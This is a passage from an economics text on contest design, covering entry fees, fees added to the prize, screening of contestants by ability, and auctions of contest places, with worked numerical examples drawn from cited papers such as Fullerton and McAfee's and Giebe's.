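The smooth decline in entry depends on contestants deciding without seeing each other's decisions. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2012), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, study the opposite case. Their contestants can enter at any time during an opening period, everyone sees each decision immediately, and nobody can reverse one. The entrants choose their effort only after the period ends. They give up a fixed income available elsewhere by entering, which affects the decision to enter in the same way as a fee.

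Contestants now enter until one more would make a loss. The number of entrants is the largest whole number n for which V/n² is greater than F, or the square root of V/F rounded down. They enter at the very start of the period because the places are profitable and latecomers find them taken.

The table compares the two cases for three potential contestants and a prize of 100.

| Fee | Average number of entrants, entry unseen | Total effort, entry unseen | Number of entrants, entry seen | Effort of each, entry seen | Total effort, entry seen |
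|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 66.7 | 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 12 | 2.91 | 65.1 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 20 | 2.35 | 52.0 | 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 40 | 1.51 | 27.4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When contestants can see how many others have entered, raising the fee from 10 to 12 reduces the number of entrants from three to two. The remaining two each spend more on research than before, but not enough to make up for the loss of the third. Each keeps a profit of 13 after the fee, because a third contestant would expect to earn only 11.1 before paying it and so stays out. Raising the fee further to 20 only reduces that profit. At a fee of 40, a single contestant enters, does no research and takes the prize.

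Revenue then rises with the fee but drops each time a contestant leaves. It climbs to 100 as the fee approaches 11.1, drops to 72 when the third contestant leaves, and climbs back to 100 as the fee approaches 25. Just above 25, the second contestant leaves and revenue falls to 25. An organiser that sets the fee slightly too high loses very little when entry is unseen but may lose most of its revenue when entry is public.

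This difference arises because contestants see their rivals' decisions in time to change their own. Learning the number of entrants afterwards has much less effect. In *Three Experimental Studies on the Design of Contests and Auctions*, Liu (2021) considers contestants who decide on entry simultaneously, then learn how many have entered before choosing their effort. At a fee of 40, each of two contestants still enters with probability 0.8. If both enter, each spends 25, while a lone entrant spends nothing. Expected total effort is 32, the same as when the number of entrants stays secret. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019) make the same prediction in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*.

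Liu shows that the equality holds only if each unit of research costs the same. If the organiser discloses the number of entrants, an entrant spends a lot against a rival and nothing when alone. If the number is secret, it spends a moderate amount every time. When each additional unit of research costs more than the last, steady spending produces more research for the same money, so the organiser should keep the number secret. When each additional unit costs less, the organiser should disclose the number.

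Fu and colleagues point out that the simultaneous game, in which contestants don't see each other's decisions, also has equilibria in which some contestants always stay out. At a fee of 20, for example, two of the three could always enter while the third never does. They concentrate on the equilibrium in which all behave alike because identical contestants have no obvious way to agree on who should stay out. That argument is convincing for strangers in an online competition, but weaker for a few firms that have competed for years and know which of them usually bid.

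### Adding the fees to the prize

An organiser that cares about research can add the fees it collects to the prize. Fu and colleagues distinguish such fees from sunk entry costs, such as the price of laboratory equipment, which nobody gets back. A sunk cost always reduces the maximum amount of research that a given prize budget can buy, but a fee doesn't necessarily do so, because the organiser can return the money to contestants through the prize.

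*Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry* (2008) considers an organiser with a fixed budget and contestants who each bear a sunk entry cost. The best contest attracts exactly two contestants and leaves them no profit. The organiser charges a fee or pays a subsidy, depending on the size of the entry cost.

Suppose an organiser has a budget of 100 and entry costs each of two contestants 5. The organiser charges each contestant a fee of 40 and offers a prize of 180. Each spends 45 on research and breaks even, so total effort is 90. With no fee and a prize of 100, total effort would be 50. If the entry cost is 30 instead, the two contestants would not both enter for a prize of 100. The organiser then does best to pay each a subsidy of 10 and offer a prize of 80, for a total effort of 40.

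Total effort in both examples equals the budget minus the contestants' entry costs. A third contestant would add another entry cost and so reduce research. Without entry costs, the organiser could turn its whole budget into research with any field of two or more contestants.

### Fees in an all-pay auction

Equal contestants in an all-pay auction expect no profit even when entry is free. If they all behave alike, any positive fee means that each decides at random whether to enter, because a place is worth paying for only if the rivals might stay away.

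The entry probability follows from what happens to an entrant that spends nothing on research. It wins only if all its rivals stay out, and it must break even like every other entrant, so

V · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = F.

With two contestants and a fee of 40, each enters with probability 0.6, compared with 0.8 in the lottery contest. An entrant picks its effort at random between 0 and 60 and spends 30 on average. Expected total effort is 36, slightly more than the 32 in the lottery contest, but fee income is 48 instead of 64. Fu and colleagues show that no contest for a single prize of this size can have a lower entry probability when all contestants behave alike.

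Small fees can keep out many contestants without much effect on research. If five contestants compete for a prize of 100 and the fee is 1, each stays out almost a third of the time. Expected total effort is still 96.3, compared with 100 when entry is free, because those who enter compete harder. Revenue is highest with no fee.

These results assume that the organiser keeps the prize if nobody enters. *Costly Participation and Default Allocations in All-Pay Contests* (Shelegia and Wilson, 2022) studies cases in which someone receives it anyway, as when a buyer renews its current supplier's contract because no rival has bid. Suppose two contestants face a fee of 40 and the organiser will toss a coin for the prize if neither pays. A contestant who stays out now has some chance of winning for free, so each contestant's probability of entering falls from 0.6 to 0.2. At a fee of 50 or more, neither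 enters, and the organiser gives away the prize without receiving any research or fees.

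## How a fee screens out weak contestants

When the US telecommunications regulator held a contest to set the standard for high-definition television, any firm could compete if it paid $200,000. *Prize and Punishment* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2013) cites this as a case where a losing firm ends up worse off than if it had not entered. One argument for such a fee is that firms with little chance of winning will not pay it, so the sponsor gets a stronger field without judging the firms itself.

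A fee may sort contestants by ability when their abilities differ and each contestant knows only its own. It could not do so in the previous section, where all contestants were equal.

### The cutoff

Suppose two contestants compete in an all-pay auction for a prize of 100. Each has an ability between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A contestant with ability t pays 1/t for each unit of effort, so one with ability 0.5 pays twice as much as one with ability 1. Each decides whether to pay the fee, F, and how much effort to make, without seeing what the other does. For now, the organiser keeps the fee.

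Abler contestants expect more profit, so there is a cutoff ability, c, above which contestants enter and below which they stay out. A contestant exactly at the cutoff is weaker than any rival that enters. It can win only if the rival stays out, so it makes no effort. The rival stays out with probability c, and the contestant at the cutoff must just break even, so

100 · c = F.

With n contestants and a prize of V, all the others must stay out, and the condition becomes V · cⁿ⁻¹ = F.

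The effort of an abler contestant follows from a small change in its plan. If it makes as much effort as a contestant whose ability is higher by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d, which is worth 100d. In equilibrium this must equal the cost of the extra effort. Effort therefore rises with ability at the rate 100t, starting from zero at the cutoff, which gives

effort = 50(t² − c²).

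| Fee | Cutoff | Expected entrants | Average ability of entrants | Average effort per entrant | Expected total effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 18.8 | 28.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The fee screens out weak contestants, but total effort falls. Average effort per entrant rises at a fee of 25 only because the contestants that would have made the least effort stay out. A contestant of any given ability makes less effort than it would without the fee.

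Two opposing effects produce this result. With free entry, a contestant with ability 1 makes an effort of 50. At a fee of 25, it would make an effort of 62.5 if it knew that its rival had entered, because the rival's ability now averages 0.625 instead of 0.5. But there is a 25 percent chance that it has no rival, in which case it would need no effort. The average is 46.9, which is also the effort it makes when it cannot see whether the rival has entered. Against a known rival, the fee raises effort only for contestants with ability above 0.5. A contestant with ability 0.5 would make an effort of 12.5 with or without the fee, and weaker entrants would make less effort than before because they would now be close to the bottom of the field.

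These effects are harder to calculate when the sponsor picks a shortlist instead of charging a fee. An entrant that has paid a fee knows only that its rivals are above the same cutoff, while a shortlisted contestant's inferences about its rivals depend on its own ability. *Restricting Entries to All-Pay Contests* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) concludes that every contestant works hardest when the sponsor admits them all, but *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* finds that a shortlist can increase total effort many times over. The theory of shortlists therefore gives little guidance on how a fee would affect effort.

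### Returning the fee to the winner

The outcome changes if the organiser adds the fees to the prize. In *Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize-Augmenting Entry Fees*, Hammond, Liu and colleagues (2019) study this arrangement in an all-pay auction with private abilities and prove that the fee that maximizes total effort is positive but finite. They also tested the theory in a laboratory experiment (see "What laboratory experiments found").

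In the example, a contestant at the cutoff now gains 100 if it is alone, because it gets its own fee back with the prize, and loses the fee otherwise. It breaks even when 100c = F(1 − c), so the cutoff is F/(100 + F), which is lower than when the organiser keeps the money. Against a rival that has entered, the winner gains 100 + F and the loser loses F, so the stakes rise to 100 + 2F. Effort becomes (50 + F)(t² − c²).

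| Fee, returned to the winner | Cutoff | Expected entrants | Expected total effort | Expected highest effort | Chance that nobody enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 0% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 44.8 | 34.6 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 11% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 50.0 | 42.2 | 25% |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 43.2 | 38.6 | 44% |

Total effort peaks at 50.5 with a fee of about 77. The highest single effort peaks at a fee of 100, so a sponsor that will use only the best result should charge more than one that values all the work.

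The gain comes from moving money towards the contestants that respond with the most effort. When the fee rises from zero to 50, a contestant with ability 1 increases its effort from 50 to 88.9, one with ability 0.5 increases its effort from 12.5 to 13.9, and one with ability 0.3 stays out. A very high fee fails because so few contestants enter that the winner rarely collects a fee from anyone else.

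Liu and colleagues ask whether any other rules would do better, and find that the best contest admits even the weakest contestants. It charges everyone a fee equal to the most a contestant can be made to lose, adds the fees to the prize and sets a minimum effort for winning. If nobody reaches the minimum, the contestants share some or all of the original prize money.

Suppose a contestant in the example can lose at most 50. The best rules then combine a fee of 50 with a minimum effort of 25. If neither contestant reaches the minimum, both get their fees back and they split the 100. Contestants with ability below 0.5 pay the fee but do no research. Each is as likely to lose 50 to a stronger rival as to gain 50 from the split, so it is willing to take part. Expected total effort is 58.3, compared with 49.4 when the same fee keeps the weakest third away. If contestants could lose up to 200,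 the two figures would be 81.3 and 43.2. As the possible loss grows, total effort approaches 100, the amount the prize could buy if every contestant had the highest ability.

*Optimal Contests with Negative Prizes* adds that when contestants' possible losses are large enough, the sponsor can use the same rules to maximize both total effort and the winner's effort.

These rules would be hard to use in practice. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that contestants have limited wealth and that the law may forbid large penalties. They also assume that contestants do not collude. If two contestants in the example agreed to do no research, each would collect 50 and the sponsor would get nothing for its money.

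### Fees when entry itself is costly

In the examples so far, returning the fee raises effort only because abilities differ. If abilities were uniform between 0.5 and 1, the best fee would be about 27 instead of 77, and if they were all the same, it would be zero. *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (Ghosh and McAfee, 2012) gives a different reason for charging, which applies even to identical contestants. In its model, submitting anything at all has a cost, such as the time spent reading and understanding the task.

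Suppose two identical contestants compete for a prize of 100, and the better entry wins. Each spends 25 to produce an entry of any kind and 1 more for each unit of quality. Without a fee, each enters with probability 0.75, and the best entry has an average quality of 42.2, counting quality as zero if neither enters. The table compares this result with those under a fee and under a subsidy, with the prize adjusted so that the organiser pays out 93.75 on average in each case.

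| | Chance that each enters | Winner's reward after the fee or subsidy | Average quality of the best entry | Average total quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee of 20 | 67% | 115.4 | 46.9 | 60.4 |
| Neither | 75% | 100 | 42.2 | 56.3 |
| Subsidy of 10 | 81% | 90.3 | 38.7 | 53.1 |

The contestants break even on average in all three cases, so the organiser has more money left for quality when fewer of them enter, as with the sunk entry costs in the previous section. A subsidy attracts more entries, but the organiser pays for them by reducing the reward for the best one.

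Ghosh and McAfee prove that a small entry fee returned to the winner improves the best entry if the cost of quality does not rise too steeply. Specifically, the ratio of marginal cost to total cost must fall as quality rises, as it does when costs are linear. They also show that, under a similar condition, no subsidy can improve the best entry.

If the cost of producing an entry rises exponentially with its quality and the prize is large, subsidizing entry raises the average quality of entries, even though charging a fee raises the quality of the best one. A question-and-answer website that wants many decent answers might therefore pay people to contribute, while a sponsor looking for one excellent design should charge an entry fee.

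### Fees for submitting a result

A sponsor can also charge contestants when they submit, once they know how good their results are. Whitmeyer's *Submission Fees in Risk-Taking Contests* (2021) considers identical contestants who each run a project whose value rises and falls at random. A project whose value reaches zero cannot recover. Each contestant decides privately when to stop and whether to pay the fee and submit the result. Continuing costs nothing, so contestants choose how much risk to take, not how much to spend.

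Suppose two contestants each have a project that starts with a value of 10 and has no tendency to rise or fall. Without a fee, the final values are spread evenly between 0 and 20, and the better project averages 13.3. If the fee is 20 percent of the prize, a contestant with an almost worthless project will submit it only if there is at least a 20 percent chance that the rival submits nothing. In equilibrium, each project ends at zero 20 percent of the time, and its other final values are spread evenly between 0 and 25. The average project is still worth 10, but the better one now averages 14.7. With a fee of half the prize, the better one averages 16.7.

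The fee helps because it makes contestants continue longer, so they fail more often but their successes are better. Whitmeyer assumes the sponsor gains nothing from the fee income, so the improvement comes entirely from the change in contestants' behaviour. If projects tend to gain value over time, the highest possible fee maximises both the total and the best result. If they tend to lose value, any fee lowers the total, although a small one still improves the best result.

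Whitmeyer stresses that a submission fee is quite different from an entry fee, which works by reducing competition. A submission fee makes competition more intense. It also screens out failed projects instead of weak contestants, which may be more useful to a sponsor when nobody can tell in advance which projects will succeed.

### When the best contestants stay away

In the example with private abilities, every contestant above the cutoff enters and everyone below it stays out. This sorting depends on what contestants would do instead of entering. *The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) confirms that the probability of entering rises steadily with ability when everyone has the same alternative, such as a fixed income elsewhere, but not when the alternative is another contest.

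In one model, each member of a large population chooses between two contests. If the only difference is that one pays every entrant more for showing up, that contest attracts a disproportionate share of the most able and the least able. The most able expect to win either contest and the least able expect to lose either, so both groups choose the higher payment. The extra entrants make that contest harder to win, which matters most to people of middling ability, so they tend to choose the other one.

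An entry fee is a negative payment for showing up. So if one contest charges a fee and a similar one is free, the one that charges should lose some of its ablest contestants as well as its weakest, and be left with too many of middling ability. Morgan, Sisak and Várdy note that if people can also stay out of both contests, the least able drop out, but entry still does not rise steadily with ability.

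Adding the fees to the prize can solve this problem. The most able contestants expect to win, so they care about the prize minus the fee. A contest that charges 50 and adds 100 to its prize becomes more attractive to them. The original result is for contestants whose effort is fixed. It also holds for contestants who choose their effort, but only if the two contests are fairly similar.

Selection can also fail in a single contest if contestants have private entry costs. Kaplan and Sela (2010), in *Effective contests*, show that low-ability contestants may then be more likely to enter and to win than high-ability ones. Sela and Kaplan (2008), in *Effective Political Contests*, apply the argument to candidates for office.

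For example, suppose winning is worth 100 to the stronger of two contestants and 90 to the weaker. Each has a private entry cost between 0 and 60, with every value equally likely. Each sees whether the other has entered before competing in an all-pay auction. If both enter, the weaker one is willing to spend up to 90, so the stronger one can expect to gain only 10 from the auction and the weaker one nothing.

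In one equilibrium, the weaker contestant always enters, and the stronger one enters only if its cost is below 10, which happens one time in six. The weaker contestant therefore has a five in six chance of taking the prize unopposed. That chance is worth 75, which covers even the highest entry cost. Overall, the weaker contestant wins 91 percent of the time. In another equilibrium, the stronger contestant always enters and the weaker one never does. The sponsor cannot choose which equilibrium occurs.

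An entry fee makes the bad equilibrium worse. A fee of 10 cancels everything the stronger contestant could gain from competing, so it never enters. The weaker one still does, because it expects to win unopposed. Kaplan and Sela propose charging only the winner. A charge of 20 reduces the value of winning to 80 for the stronger contestant and 70 for the weaker, so a five in six chance of winning unopposed is worth only 58.3 to the weaker one. If its entry cost is higher than that, it stays out. The stronger one then enters more often, which discourages the weaker one further, until the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the stronger one always enters. The sponsor gets the stronger contestant as the winner, but without a rival that contestant has no reason to do any research.

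### Wealth and missing information

A contestant may stay out because it cannot raise the money, even if it would be likely to win. This problem is common in auctions. *On the Continuous Equilibria of Affiliated-Value, All-Pay Auctions with Private Budget Constraints* (Kotowski and Li, 2013) models bidders who each have a private limit on what they can pay.

In the earlier example, the winner gets its fee of 25 back. Suppose half of all potential contestants have the staff and equipment to compete but not the cash for the fee, and that this has nothing to do with their ability. Those that can pay then have at least an even chance of facing no rival. Even the least able of them can expect to gain, since it wins 100 half the time and loses 25 otherwise. The fee therefore screens out nobody for lack of ability. Expected total effort is 12.5, compared with 44.8 if everyone could pay and 33.3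 with no fee.

This objection applies especially to the best rules that Liu and colleagues found, because those rules set the fee at the most a contestant can lose. If contestants differ in wealth, a fee set at the richest contestant's limit excludes the rest.

Giebe's argument for auctions, that a sponsor needs to know a lot to set the right fee, also applies here. In the example, a returned fee of 50 keeps out the weakest third of contestants however good or bad they are, so a sponsor facing a poor field will still admit most of it. The share that stays out also depends on the number of potential contestants. With ten instead of two, the same fee would keep out 89 percent of them, and on average only 1.15 would enter.

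The spread of abilities matters just as much. A returned fee of 77 raises total effort from 33.3 to 50.5 when abilities range from 0 to 1, but if they actually range from 0.5 to 1, the same fee reduces total effort from 66.7 to 65.8. A shortlist has a similar drawback, since *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* finds that the number of contestants that maximizes total effort depends heavily on the distribution of ability.

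## Auctioning the places

A sponsor that knows too little to set an entry fee can auction the places and let the firms' bids set the price. When firms differ, the sponsor also needs the auction to admit the best ones, which requires better firms to bid more. Fullerton and McAfee show that in ordinary auctions they may not.

The bids must at least be binding. Sellers of complex assets often ask for non-binding first-round bids, then invite the highest bidders to inspect the asset and bid again. Ye (2007) shows that this practice, known as indicative bidding, has no equilibrium in which all bidders follow the same rule and those with better prospects bid more, so the seller cannot rely on it to produce the right shortlist. Ye finds that auctions of entry rights with binding bids can produce the right shortlist under certain conditions. Kagel, Pevnitskaya and Ye (2008) single out a uniform-price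 version, in which the first-stage bids set an entry fee.

How much an entry auction improves on free entry depends on what firms know when they bid. Bhattacharya, Roberts and Sweeting (2014), in *Regulating bidder participation in auctions*, compare the two for construction contracts and find that the advantage does not consistently rise or fall as bidders' early information about their own costs becomes more precise. They use data on bridge-building contracts in Oklahoma and Texas to predict that an entry auction would increase efficiency.

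### What a place is worth to the last firm in

Suppose a sponsor sells two places in a lottery contest at a uniform price, the highest losing bid. A small change in a firm's bid affects the outcome only if the firm is almost tied with the highest losing bidder. Otherwise the firm would have won or lost anyway, and at the same price. It should therefore bid what a place is worth to it if there is such a tie.

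The value of a place in a contest depends on who has the other places, unlike the value of a painting, which is the same to a bidder whoever else is bidding. If better firms bid more, a firm that ties for the last place would be the weakest entrant, so its bid should equal the profit it would make as the weakest entrant.

A low-cost firm gains much less from its low costs when it is the weakest entrant than when it faces an average rival. Suppose the prize is 100. If the weakest entrant has a unit cost of 2 and its rival has a unit cost of 1, the weakest entrant wins one time in three and expects a profit of 11.1. If the weakest entrant has a unit cost of 1, its rival's must be even lower. Against a rival with a unit cost of 0.5, it has the same chance of winning and the same expected profit.

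The difficulty disappears if the firms that enter do not compete with each other. Anderlini and Kim (2024), in *Tournament Auctions*, study a second-price auction for a single right to bid against one further opponent. Suppose the opponent's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A bidder with a value of 80 would pay up to 32 to face this opponent, and one with a value of 40 would pay up to 8. These amounts depend only on the bidder's own value, so the bidder with the highest value wins. In another version, the winner's first bid carries over to the second stage, and bidders offer more than the object is worth to them.

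### The condition on costs

With two places, a firm with unit cost c that enters alongside a rival with unit cost x expects a profit of

P · [x/(c + x)]²

before any fixed costs. Its bid is the average of this expression over all the costs below c that the rival might have. Let H(c) be the share of firms with costs below c, and h(c) the density of firms at c. Fullerton and McAfee prove that lower-cost firms bid more if

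c · h(c)/H(c)

falls as c rises. The expression gives the percentage by which the number of firms with lower costs grows when c rises by 1 percent. If it is constant or rises with c, no equilibrium of the auction reliably admits the best firms.

If costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum b, then h(c) is 1/b and H(c) is c/b, so the expression equals 1 at every cost. Whatever a firm's own cost, a better rival's cost is equally likely to be any fraction r of it between 0 and 1. The profit formula depends only on r, so every firm calculates the same bid, which is P times the average of [r/(1 + r)]². That average is 3/2 − 2 ln 2, or about 0.114.

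With a prize of 100, every firm would bid 11.4, and the sponsor would learn nothing about their costs from the bids. Identical bids are also unstable, because if the sponsor had to draw lots, a low-cost firm would expect to face an average rival instead of a better one, and would want to bid more than 11.4 to be sure of a place.

If costs are instead spread evenly between 1 and 2, the expression is c/(c − 1), which falls as c rises, and the auction works. With a prize of 100, the bids are:

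| Unit cost | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | 25.0 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 19.3 | 18.3 |

No firm can now have a cost below 1. A firm with a cost close to 1 knows that any better rival can be only slightly better, so it expects to win about half the time, whereas a firm with a cost of 2 may face a rival twice as efficient. If three firms bid, the price averages 19.4.

In other cases a high-cost firm would calculate a higher bid than a low-cost firm, which is the wrong order. Suppose costs range from 0 to 1 and the density of firms triples from one end of the range to the other. A firm with a cost near 0 would calculate a bid of 11.4, and a firm with a cost of 1 would calculate 13.6. A uniform-price auction is safest when all firms face a common minimum cost, such as the price of the same equipment, and riskiest when a few might be able to do the research for almost nothing.

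A discriminatory-price auction, in which each winner pays its own bid, does not solve the problem. Each firm bids what it would expect to pay if it won a uniform-price auction. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to b, every firm again bids 11.4.

### Firms that already have a design

Fullerton and McAfee find a more serious failure when firms have equal costs but differ in what they have already invented. In this version, each firm brings an existing design to the contest and can submit it if its later research produces nothing better. After entering, firms learn how good their rivals' designs are.

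A good enough design stops all further research. If F is the share of possible innovations that are worse than the best entrant's design, nobody does any research when

F ≥ e^(−c/P).

With a prize of 100 and a cost of 10 per unit of effort, this happens when the leader's design is above the 90.5th percentile. One more draw then has less than a 10 percent chance of beating it, so it is not worth 10 to anybody. With two entrants, the leader stops well before its rival does. A leader whose design is above the 70.4th percentile does no research and waits to see whether its rival can overtake it.

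A firm bidding for one of two places again considers its profit as the weaker entrant. In that position its own design is worthless, because the leader's is better. All that matters is how good the leader's design is, and the better the firm's own design, the better the leader's must be. If designs are spread evenly across the percentiles, the firms calculate these bids:

| Percentile of the firm's own design | Profit it expects as the weaker entrant |
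|---|---|
| 0 | 22.6 |
| 50 | 19.7 |
| 80 | 4.4 |
| 95 | 0 |

The firms with the best designs would bid nothing. If one of them entered as the weaker firm, its rival's design would be so good that neither would do any research, and the weaker firm would be certain to lose. Fullerton and McAfee prove that this prevents any uniform-price auction from reliably selecting the firms with the best designs, whatever the distribution.

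McAfee (1999), in *Four Issues in Auctions and Market Design*, describes the same problem in an industry. A government auctions three licences in a market that can support only two firms, so the weakest licensee will fail. A firm that ties for the last licence would be the weakest licensee, so it should bid zero, and so should every other firm. But if they all bid zero, any firm could secure a licence with a tiny bid, so this is not an equilibrium. McAfee concludes that every equilibrium of this auction sometimes gives the licences to the wrong firms.

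### The contestant-selection auction

Fullerton and McAfee's solution is the contestant-selection auction, in which every firm submits a bid and pays it whether or not it wins a place. The m highest bidders enter, and the sponsor pays each of them a fixed interim prize, K. They then compete for the main prize as usual.

The contestant-selection auction changes what a firm gains from a slightly higher bid. In a uniform-price auction, a firm compares the value of a place with the price and prefers to lose if the place is worth less. In the contestant-selection auction, the firm has already paid, so, as McAfee explains, it always prefers to win a place if the place has any value.

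Suppose a firm considers bidding enough to overtake rivals that are slightly better than those it already beats. The extra payment is certain. In return it gets a slightly higher chance of a place, and in the cases where the higher bid makes the difference, it enters as the weakest firm and also receives K. In equilibrium the extra payment equals the extra chance multiplied by the sum of these two gains. A firm's bid is the total of all such steps from the lowest quality up to its own:

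B(w) = ∫₀ʷ [π(y, y) + K] · g(y) dy.

Here w is the firm's quality, π(y, y) is the profit that a firm of quality y would make as the weakest entrant, and g(y) is the density of the quality of the rival it has to beat, the m-th best of the others. The profit π(y, y) may rise or fall with quality, but better firms bid more as long as π(y, y) + K is positive.

In the earlier example, with costs spread evenly from 0 to b, π(y, y) is always 11.4. Each firm then bids (11.4 + K) multiplied by its chance of getting a place. If three firms compete for two places, a firm fails to get one only when both rivals have lower costs.

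| Cost, as a fraction of b | Chance of a place | Bid with no interim prize | Bid with an interim prize of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.25 | 94% | 10.7 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.75 | 44% | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The uniform-price auction could not tell these firms apart, but here their bids put them in the right order.

The interim prize costs the sponsor nothing on average. Each firm raises its bid by K times its chance of a place, and with m places those chances add up to m. The extra bids therefore bring in mK, which is what the sponsor pays out. In the example, an interim prize of 5 raises the three firms' total average payment from 22.7 to 32.7, and the sponsor returns the extra 10 to the two entrants. The contest costs the sponsor 77.3 with or without the interim prize. Fullerton and McAfee also prove that when a uniform-price auction does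 select the best firms, the two auctions cost the same on average.

The auction in this example would work without an interim prize, but McAfee's licence example shows why one is sometimes needed. The third licensee earns nothing, so without an interim prize every firm would bid zero. If four firms bid for the three licences and each winner receives an interim prize of 5, a firm bids 5 times its probability of winning a licence. That gives a bid of 5 for the best possible firm, 4.4 for one of median quality and 0 for the worst. The three best firms win, but the government raises no net revenue because it collects 15 on average and pays out 15.

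The proof also assumes that a better firm earns at least as much as a weaker one would against the same rivals. This is true when firms differ in costs, but it can fail when they differ in designs. In the earlier example, a leader with a design at the 70th percentile earns about 28, while a rival with a worse design earns about 35. The leader does almost no research, hoping its design will be enough, and the rival usually overtakes it. A firm with a fairly good design might therefore prefer a worse one, so its bid need not reflect the quality of its design.

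### Losing bidders pay too

The obvious objection is that some firms pay and get nothing. In the example with costs from 0 to b and no interim prize, the firm left out pays 4.5 on average. With ten bidders for the two places, the eight losers together pay a third of all the money collected. Firms still take part because they can always bid less, and because the chance of a place is worth the money when they bid. For instance, the firm with a cost of half the maximum pays 8.5 for prospects worth 13.8. But a firm that lost might well not bid in the sponsor's next tournament, and the model doesn't account for this.

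Raising the interim prize from 5 to 50 leaves the sponsor's expected cost unchanged but increases the loser's average payment from 6.5 to 24.5. A sponsor should therefore keep the interim prize as small as possible, and Giebe notes that a negligible one is enough.

McAfee wrote in 1999 that, to his knowledge, nobody used all-pay auctions in practice. But firms routinely bear the cost of unsuccessful proposals and prototypes, and Giebe, who interprets shortlisting as an entry auction, treats these costs as bids. The result on the sponsor's cost does not apply here, because the sponsor does not receive what firms spend on a prototype. With two places and an interim prize of 5, the sponsor would pay out 110 and collect nothing.

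### When ability replaces effort

Giebe reaches a more favourable conclusion about ordinary auctions by defining a firm's advantage differently. In his model, all firms have the same cost per unit of effort, but each has some ability that counts as effort already made. A firm with an ability of 10 in effect starts with ten free draws from the pool of possible innovations. Each firm's chance of winning is the sum of its ability and effort divided by the total for all competitors.

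With n contestants, each firm does just enough research to bring its ability and effort together to

k = (n − 1)P/(n²c).

A firm with more ability spends less on research, but every firm ends up with the same total and the same chance of winning. The profit of a firm with ability a, before fixed costs, is

P/n − c(k − a).

This formula doesn't depend on the rivals' abilities, so a place has a definite value to each firm, and abler firms value it more. Uniform-price and discriminatory-price auctions therefore both select the best firms.

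Suppose four firms have abilities of 10, 9, 8 and 7, a unit of effort costs 1, and the sponsor offers a prize of 100 and two places. Each entrant exerts enough effort to bring the sum of its ability and effort to 25, so the firms value a place at 35, 34, 33 and 32. The best two enter, pay 33 each and make profits of 2 and 1. The sponsor's net cost is 34. If the sponsor raises the prize to 120, the firms do more research, but they also bid 5 more for a place, so the fee rises to 38 and the winners' profits stay the same. The sponsor loses a little by not knowing the firms' abilities, since it could otherwise have charged each winner 34 when the prize was 100.

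In Giebe's model, the best number of contestants can be more than two, whereas in Fullerton and McAfee's model two are generally enough. An extra firm brings ability that the sponsor does not have to pay for, which Giebe compares to a second opinion. In the example, the sponsor could get the same combined total of 50 from three firms by offering a prize of 75 and charging each firm 15.3. Its net cost would be 29, compared with 34 for two firms. If taking part cost each firm 6, however, the sponsor's net cost would be 46 with two firms and 47 with three.

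These results require a prize large enough for even the ablest contestant to do some research. With a prize of 100 and two places, a firm with an ability of 30 would already exceed the common total of 25. Its rivals would then have to guess how strong it was, and the simple formula for the value of a place would no longer apply. A prize of more than 120 would avoid this.

The two models suit different kinds of advantage. A company whose staff or computers are more productive has a lower cost for every unit of research it does, as in Fullerton and McAfee's model. A company that has worked on a similar problem before may instead save a fixed amount of work, as in Giebe's. In the published version of his paper, effort and ability must be perfect substitutes. A sponsor that expects its contestants to differ in both ways has no guarantee that an ordinary auction will pick the right ones.

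### What bids reveal to rivals

The other contestants may also infer a firm's strength from its bid. If they adjust their research in response, the firm has a reason to bid more or less than a place is worth to it.

A firm can gain by appearing strong to a weaker rival but lose by appearing strong to a stronger one. In a lottery contest for a prize of 100, a firm with a unit cost of 1 expects a profit of 29.8 against a rival with a unit cost of 1.2. If the firm could persuade this rival that its own cost was only 0.8, the rival would cut its effort from 20.7 to 20, and the firm's profit would rise to 30.6. A stronger rival with a cost of 0.8 would respond to the same bluff by slightly increasing its effort, and the firm's profit would fall from 19.8 to 19.4. The effects are small here because the firms have fairly similar costs.

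Fullerton and McAfee avoid the issue by assuming that contestants learn each other's costs after entering, so a misleading bid deceives no one. Giebe considers this reasonable when firms know each other well enough to judge a rival as soon as they learn its identity. The assumption is less convincing for newcomers, whose bids may be the only evidence of their strength.

In Giebe's own model the sponsor publishes the bids, but firms gain nothing by misleading each other, because each contestant brings its own total up to k whatever the others' abilities are. However, Giebe also considers a contest in which the sponsor, instead of paying a fixed prize, weighs each contestant's asking price against the quality of its innovation. That contest has many other equilibria, in which a firm may want to influence what its rivals believe. If the prize is too small, a firm may also use its bid to scare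 others into dropping out after the auction, and the firms that leave are not necessarily the weakest.

### Letting the bids decide how many enter

In all these auctions the sponsor fixes the number of places in advance, but it might prefer to see the bids first and admit more firms if the field is strong. Lu and Ye, in *Efficient and Optimal Mechanisms with Private Information Acquisition Costs*, show that choosing the number this way can make an ordinary auction fail where it would otherwise work.

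In one model of auctioned entry rights, bidders compete to buy an object, not to win a research prize. Each must pay a private cost to find out what the object is worth to it, and only those with entry rights may do so. With a fixed number of places, uniform-price, discriminatory-price and all-pay auctions all select the bidders with the lowest costs, but only the all-pay auction does so when the number of places depends on the bids.

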